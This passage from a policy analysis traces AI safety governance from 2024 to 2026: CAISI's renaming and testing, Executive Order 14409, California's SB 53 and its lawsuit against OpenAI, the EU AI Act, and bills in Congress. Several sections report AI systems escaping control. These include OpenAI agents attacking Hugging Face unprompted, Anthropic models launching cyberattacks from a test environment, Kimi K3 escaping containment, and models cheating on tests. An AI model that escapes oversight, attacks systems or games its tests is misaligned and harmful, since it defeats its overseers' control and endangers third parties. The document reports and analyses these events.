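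Congress had passed no law on advanced AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. Critics objected that a law written to keep factories supplied during the Korean War was a poor basis for supervising software. The reporting requirement was fairly weak, since companies had to report test results but their models did not have to pass the tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

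Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He had campaigned against it as a threat to innovation, and on 23 January he signed a new order about America's "global AI dominance". The change of party explains the timing, and rivalry with China was, if anything, a reason to repeal the order. Nobody's income depended on the reports, and the president could end them on his own.

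In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's new AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. These voluntary agreements survived the revocation, probably because the companies also benefited from them. They got free help finding flaws from testers who could consult government experts on weapons and hacking.

### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own within the standards agency NIST the same month. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. British ministers may have chosen the new name with Washington's views in mind, as well as the threat from criminals. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick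 renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

| | US AI Safety Institute, to June 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 | British institute, from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Reduce risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | Work with industry, test for "demonstrable" security risks, assess foreign AI | Study serious risks with security implications |
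| Cyber and biological risks | Included | Included | Included |
| Bias and wider social harm | Included | Discrimination dropped; censorship in Chinese models added | Bias dropped; some work on persuasion and emotional dependence |
| Loss of control | Included | Little published | Continued, with new money |
| Yearly funding | About $10 million | About $10 million, then $15 million in 2026 | Almost six times CAISI's in 2026 |
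| Published tests of named models | American | Chinese | American and Chinese |

After its renaming, the British institute mostly kept working on AI failures that don't involve an attacker, which the Center for AI Policy had worried it would leave out. In April 2025 it published tests of whether models can copy themselves onto other computers, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. Bias was dropped from its remit, as ministers had said it would be.

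In America the change went further. Lutnick's list of CAISI's duties did not mention loss of control, although the centre kept some expertise in it. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, and in December 2025 the centre published research on how models cheat in tests (NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*). The American government's interest in bias shifted from whether models discriminate against people to whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda.

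Funding doesn't explain these changes. CAISI's basic budget for 2026 was $10 million, the same as in 2024 and 2025, according to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*. A government loan of $10 million, spread over two years, raised the 2026 total to about $15 million (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). That is less than half the average cost of one project to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

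### What CAISI tested and what it published

CAISI published at least five assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. In the first, it evaluated DeepSeek's models on performance, cost, security and censorship, and warned that the company was helping Chinese AI spread around the world (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model but was behind the leading American models.

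That looks like the "redirected" outcome of the imaginary weapons test, but published reports are a poor guide to how CAISI spent its time, because much of its work on American models was private. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST (2026), and developers often gave it versions of their models with some safeguards removed so that testers could see what the models were capable of. In 2025 it also worked with the British institute to find security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, which the companies then fixed (NIST, 2025).

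The later reports on Chinese models also contain more about safety than the first one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model whose weights anyone can download. It was about as capable as an American model released six months earlier, and in hacking it was only about four months behind. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of the ten tasks testers gave it that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

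Such findings can help a hospital or bank decide whether to use the model. They do less to stop misuse, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. The report also has material with no obvious bearing on safety, including mathematics scores and the company's stock market value.

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication continue. Budd (2026) praised open research in general, but also stressed that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

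The GLM-5.2 report came out about two weeks after Budd's letter, so the halt either didn't cover Chinese models or didn't last. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, followed later in July. The rivalry argument evidently helped defend publishing tests of Chinese models, but it gives officials much less reason to publish the faults of American models, which could embarrass American companies in front of foreign customers.

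Even the testing driven by rivalry with China had gaps. By August CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although Trump's 2025 AI plan had asked for them. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, demanded an explanation. The GLM-5.2 report has no censorship test.

### Fear of hacking brings testing back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older ones. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of fast innovation without guardrails, which the White House had adopted to beat China. The new agreements allowed testing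 in classified settings and were meant partly to help officials understand "the state of international AI competition".

CAISI was in some disorder. In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. In May the Commerce Department took details of the new agreements off its website without explanation. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), and NIST's director took over temporarily.

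Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up the following procedure:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, working with other officials, develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
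3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, and the partners use the model to strengthen their defences before others get it.

The last step could prevent a lot of harm. If a bank's engineers can use a new model before criminals do, they have some time to find and fix the flaws it would reveal. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It asked officials to help organizations that can't afford large security teams, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

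But the order covers fewer dangers than Biden's did. It would not cover a model that could help design a virus but was bad at hacking. It also omits loss of control. Six weeks after the order, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face unprompted. A test of hacking skill can show that a model could carry out such an attack, but not whether it would try. The Congressional Research Service described the order as part of a shift from safety, in the sense of keeping AI in line with human values, to security against attack.

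The order also says that nothing in its section on testing authorizes a compulsory licence or advance approval for new models. Companies can decline to take part, and the order creates no penalty for doing so.

### From ninety days to thirty

Trump had planned to sign a different version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each covered model, while some industry officials wanted 14. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found only one other notable difference in the signed version, which added the Commerce Secretary to the chain of consultation. Its analyst Sean Cooksey concluded that Sacks succeeded in delaying the order but ultimately lost, because the president signed practically the same document.

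The length of the wait matters a good deal if Chinese developers are close behind. Khanna said the gap could be three to six months. If so, a 30-day wait would use up between a sixth and a third of the American lead, and a 90-day wait between half and all of it. These fractions overstate the loss, because a company can keep developing its next model and using the new one internally during the government's review. But they help explain why the period was shortened while the rest of the order survived. A similar result follows from the S + r(a − c) illustration, since officials can keep a slow test by shortening it.

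A shorter test may miss more faults. Testers with 30 days will find the ones that show up quickly, but a model that misbehaves only after weeks of work on the same task could easily pass. Nobody outside the government can say how much safety testing the lost 60 days would have added, partly because the tests are classified.

### The government stops two releases

On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out licensing, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic took both models off the market, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign.

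Lutnick's letter relied on a 2018 export law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The letter therefore didn't break the executive order, whose licensing clause limits only what officials can do under the section that contains it.

An export law was an odd tool to use because it is aimed at danger from foreigners, and an American criminal could have used the same hacking skills. But it did get results. Leicht reports that over several rounds of talks, Anthropic explained the filters that made Fable 5 refuse dangerous requests and agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Lutnick withdrew the controls within weeks, saying that his department had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos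 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

On 26 June, without waiting for a letter, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI released the models more widely on 9 July, after the administration had approved (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Google said in July that it had given the government a model built for cybersecurity before releasing it (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

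Leicht's account of both interventions is therefore well supported. His claim that CAISI came back from near death is only partly right. It seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the model went offline, but the results had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. Cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders debated the decision among themselves. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to let Anthropic reopen access.

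If test results don't determine the outcome, a company such as Anthropic can't tell what it has to fix, and a dangerous model might get through because its developer has influential friends. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks earlier and so had not hired the experts they needed.

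Critics with very different politics now say that the United States has a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, argues that other companies saw what happened to Anthropic and understood that "voluntary" requests were not voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion. The Center accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, but doesn't trust an administration that was already fighting Anthropic in court to decide on such restrictions alone and in secret.

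### Rules that only the companies can read

The White House said in August that it had finished the framework for voluntary testing by its deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The officials planned to give the details only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with other governments.

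If the American rules kept new models from foreign governments until release, safety could suffer because OpenAI and Anthropic would lose one of their best outside examiners, the British institute. It has more money than CAISI and finds faults that others miss. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISI found.

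The White House declined to explain the secrecy to Axios, but the order suggests some reasons. Attackers could learn from the tests which kinds of hacking a model does well, and developers could train a model to score low on a published test without making it any safer. Companies also don't want competitors to see their unreleased products, and the order requires the government to protect their intellectual property. These are decent reasons to hide test questions and trade secrets, but they don't explain why the public can't see the procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified and publishing a simple threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. Biden's order had such a public threshold.

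Outside experts have a different worry about the NSA's role, which is that its director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch the agency's mistakes. There are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although the choice gives some companies early use of the most powerful models. The paper proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish what a partner must show.

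Those centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But many depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to contradict it. Publishing the criteria for partners looks like the easier half of the proposal, because it would reveal nothing about how to hack.

Another conflict, which has had less attention, is that the NSA is a likely customer for the models it examines. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA breaks into foreign computers, so 30 days of early access to an excellent hacking tool is valuable to it. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models during that time, but if officials wrote any, they are in the unpublished framework. After Dual_EC,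 it is reasonable to ask whether the agency would report every flaw it found with such a tool.

### What brought testing back

American policy on AI reversed while several of the usual causes of such a change stayed the same. Trump was president both when the government scaled back its supervision of AI in early 2025 and when it began to block model releases in June 2026. Republicans controlled Congress throughout, and rivalry with China was intense in both years. The main change was in what the models could do. Fear of hacking, which bankers and officials could easily picture, seems to explain the return of testing much better than fear of losing to China does.

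The order does not name China, and the rivalry argument counted against the interventions. The political risk firm Stratfor warned in June that holding back American models could slow innovation and hand Chinese developers a victory abroad, but the government still held them back. This is some evidence against the prediction that growing rivalry weakens measures that slow a country down, though the prediction makes an exception for accidents and public alarm, and there was plenty of alarm.

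Security concern therefore restored some safety content and gave it more force than Biden's order had. Before 2026 the government could test a model but had never stopped one. It is less clear whether the concern also caused the narrowing and the secrecy. The NSA routinely classifies its work, so giving it the lead made secrecy likely, as Leicht had feared. But Britain also put security first. UK AISI works with the country's cybersecurity agency and took a former official of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, as interim director. It still publishes a good deal, including its tests of the hacking skills of two Chinese models. Britain may find openness easier because it has fewer AI companies to embarrass.

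Accidents appear to have started widening the American agenda again. NIST has published advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of advanced models. Testers have already faced such incidents; Leicht mentions Anthropic models launching cyberattacks from inside the British institute's test environment. NIST is also collecting comments until February 2027 on how to measure how much AI helps people attempting a task (NIST). The centre is named CAISSI in these documents, apparently to include "Super Intelligence".

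### Models that nobody has to submit

The new framework works because American companies want to stay on good terms with their government. Chinese companies have no such incentive. "China doesn't care about that", a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The framework also states that it does not restrict open models once they are released.

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The joint test by UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build cyberattacks, according to a quotation in Khanna's letter. In the American system, such a result might have delayed the release. Moonshot published the weights before the end of the month. In August, the model reportedly escaped a test environment and reached the open internet.

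## AI laws that rest on public safety: California and the European Union

The federal government's testing of AI models is formally voluntary, but California and the European Union (EU) have passed binding laws. Sponsors presented these laws mainly as protection for the public, and opponents soon attacked both as a handicap in the AI race.

### A veto and a smaller law

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, to hire outside auditors every year and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Supporters included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union. Google, Meta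 and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that national security called for federal rules instead of state ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, so the public could feel safe while a smaller model caused harm. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, warned that the fight over the bill had left behind an organized opposition that would be more effective next time.

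Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report in June 2025 recommended mostly transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements are:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.
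- Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and then follow it.
- Companies may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers.

Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and OpenAI and Meta opposed it much less than they had opposed SB 1047. They had less to object to because Wiener had left out the shutdown requirement, the audits and the power to hold back a dangerous model. An appeal to public safety evidently doesn't exempt a measure from bargaining. SB 53 passed by dropping safety provisions, much as the federal testing order survived with a shorter review period.

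### How California has applied it

Large developers have published their plans, so outsiders can hold them to what they wrote. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI denied the accusation. A company can also comply by loosening its plan, but it must publish and explain the change.

The state's biggest AI case so far relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of the company's AI agents took part. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly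 disclosed only 27.

California wrote SB 53 with disasters in mind, and the law's definitions may explain the choice. It counts loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, the first serious incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

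The older law has small penalties. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities Bonta sued, the fines would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). Courts can count violations in other ways, and Bonta also wants orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices, which probably matter more. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. No court has yet tested these allegations. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues for the suit entirely on the basis of danger to the public.

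### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws, and in 2025 the AI industry's allies tried twice to get it to override state AI laws. Senators shortened the House's proposed ten-year ban on enforcing those laws to five years and limited it to states that wanted federal broadband money, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*. In July, they voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

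That vote exaggerates the opposition to the ban, because even Ted Cruz, its main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The vote is also weak evidence of support for rules on catastrophic risks, because many senators were worried about child safety and copyright, and SB 53 wasn't yet law.

Supporters made a second attempt that autumn, hoping to put the ban into the annual defence act. President Trump presented it as a matter of national security and cited competition with China, according to Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. By early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had conceded that the defence act "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is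 fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, left-wingers such as Bernie Sanders, and Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon. The coalition's members agree on little else, and they did not need a shared view of China to oppose the ban.

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money. An order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on how judges rule and how easily the threats deter states.

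In the summer of 2026 the Justice Department backed Elon Musk's company xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude pictures of real people (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The ban does not obviously help China. In September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and xAI appealed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case, so other states can learn little from the ruling about whether their own laws would survive a challenge.

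Colorado's law was meant to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed it by July 2026, when a federal proposal singled it out for criticism. The law was as public-spirited as SB 53, but it would have burdened thousands of ordinary employers, lenders and landlords, whereas SB 53 burdens a handful of rich developers, most of which already published something similar to what it requires.

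New York passed a law modeled on California's, and Illinois legislators approved one that also requires outside audits. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that borrowed heavily from these state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. This is a useful kind of policy feedback, because companies that already comply with a state's rules have less reason to resist similar federal ones.

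But the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states objected. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because it would override state laws (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). Some conservatives disliked it too, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called overriding the states a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

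The sponsors narrowed the override when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation says it would now displace only new state rules on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for the most advanced models. However, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still describes a three-year override of laws on AI development. If King is right, SB 53 might stay in force, but California might be unable to update it, for instance to cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face, so the law could drift out of date.

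SB 53 has survived its first attacks intact, but it has been in force for less than a year. Its status as a statute may also have protected it more than its public safety rationale did. One president could revoke the reporting duty Biden imposed by executive order in a day, whereas removing SB 53 takes an act of Congress, a court ruling or a vote of the California legislature.

### Europe keeps some duties and delays others

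The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, as well as creating a single market for AI. It excludes military and national security uses, so supporters could not easily have presented it as a way to win an arms race.

Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document how the models work, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses a *systemic risk*, meaning that it could do large-scale harm across the EU, if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

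The last duty covers much of the same ground as the security standards in Biden's diffusion rule. The American government dropped those standards along with a system of chip controls meant to keep the country ahead, while the European Union and California still have the rules on guarding model weights that they adopted to protect the public. This is some evidence that rules justified by public safety are more durable. However, the diffusion rule's standards were more specific, and SB 53 mostly lets companies decide how much protection is enough.

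The EU could do little to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in their first year. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion, far more than California's $1 million penalty. After four months, it is too early to tell whether the Commission will use these powers against companies that the American government wants to protect.

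The EU has already delayed other parts of the Act. Rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, partly because of heavy regulation. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, but that November it proposed to postpone the high-risk rules as part of a package to make Europe more competitive. The new dates are December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

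The EU also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. But its choice of what to delay resembles what happened in the American states. The high-risk rules fall on banks, manufacturers and employers all over Europe, while most developers of the largest models are American and have no voters there. When local businesses had to pay for a safety rule, concern about competitiveness was enough to delay it, even without a military rival.

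### What the summer's attacks changed in Congress

The hacking incidents of 2026 made more American politicians willing to regulate AI, and by September members of both parties were proposing laws (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him "we must slow down development" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*).

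| Proposal | Main provision | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Outside experts assess the largest developers every six months | Commerce Department |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Government tests of advanced AI, including for loss of control | Energy Department |
| Lieu and Moran | A "kill switch" in powerful models, and orders to use it | Homeland Security Department |
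| Thune and Klobuchar | Companies test for catastrophic risks and report them | Text not public in mid-September |
| Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Up to 20 years in prison for violators |

The FRONTIER Act would restore some of what California gave up. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether its safety plan was good enough. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. King thinks competition among these organizations will raise their quality, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. But a developer might also prefer a lenient one, so their quality also depends on whether the department revokes licences for shoddy work. King points out that a start-up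 could spend far more than $10 billion and still escape the strictest duties because it had no revenue yet.

The sponsors present the bill mostly as a public safety measure. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), three of the six sponsors mention American leadership or competitiveness, and none names China. Obernolte and Trahan treat competitiveness mainly as something the bill must not harm. Only Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, treats safety as a way to compete, saying that innovation and guardrails are both needed "to stay ahead of our adversaries". She also cites the escape of an AI system that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the situation "a four-alarm fire" and doesn't mention competition.

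Trahan also told a meeting in September that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Roll Call. That arrangement is a direct alternative to the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409.

Opponents of restrictions invoked China more explicitly. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China". He said companies could choose to slow down themselves. Trump called the warnings a "hoax".

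The Senate came closer to a bill than these statements suggest. A draft would have legally required AI companies to take reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 10 September, senators hoped to introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week (Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Alarm had widened support for a law, but its contents were still unsettled. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

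### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, and many people may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide most votes outside some local contests.

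The campaign money is more surprising, given Callander's theory that the industry's political power grows with its size. Gage counts $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules and $27.9 million from groups that favour light regulation. One election doesn't refute the theory, especially since the industry also lobbies in other ways.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and a narrower override of state laws. Basu predicted in September that agreement on federal regulation was unlikely before 2029, whoever won. The president's veto is the main obstacle. On the early count that Hashim used, Democrats could have 56 senators and up to 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need at least 11 Republican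 senators and 29 Republican representatives. Trump, who described the stakes in September as "Whoever wins AI wins," might still sign a bill if he came to see opposing it as a losing position.
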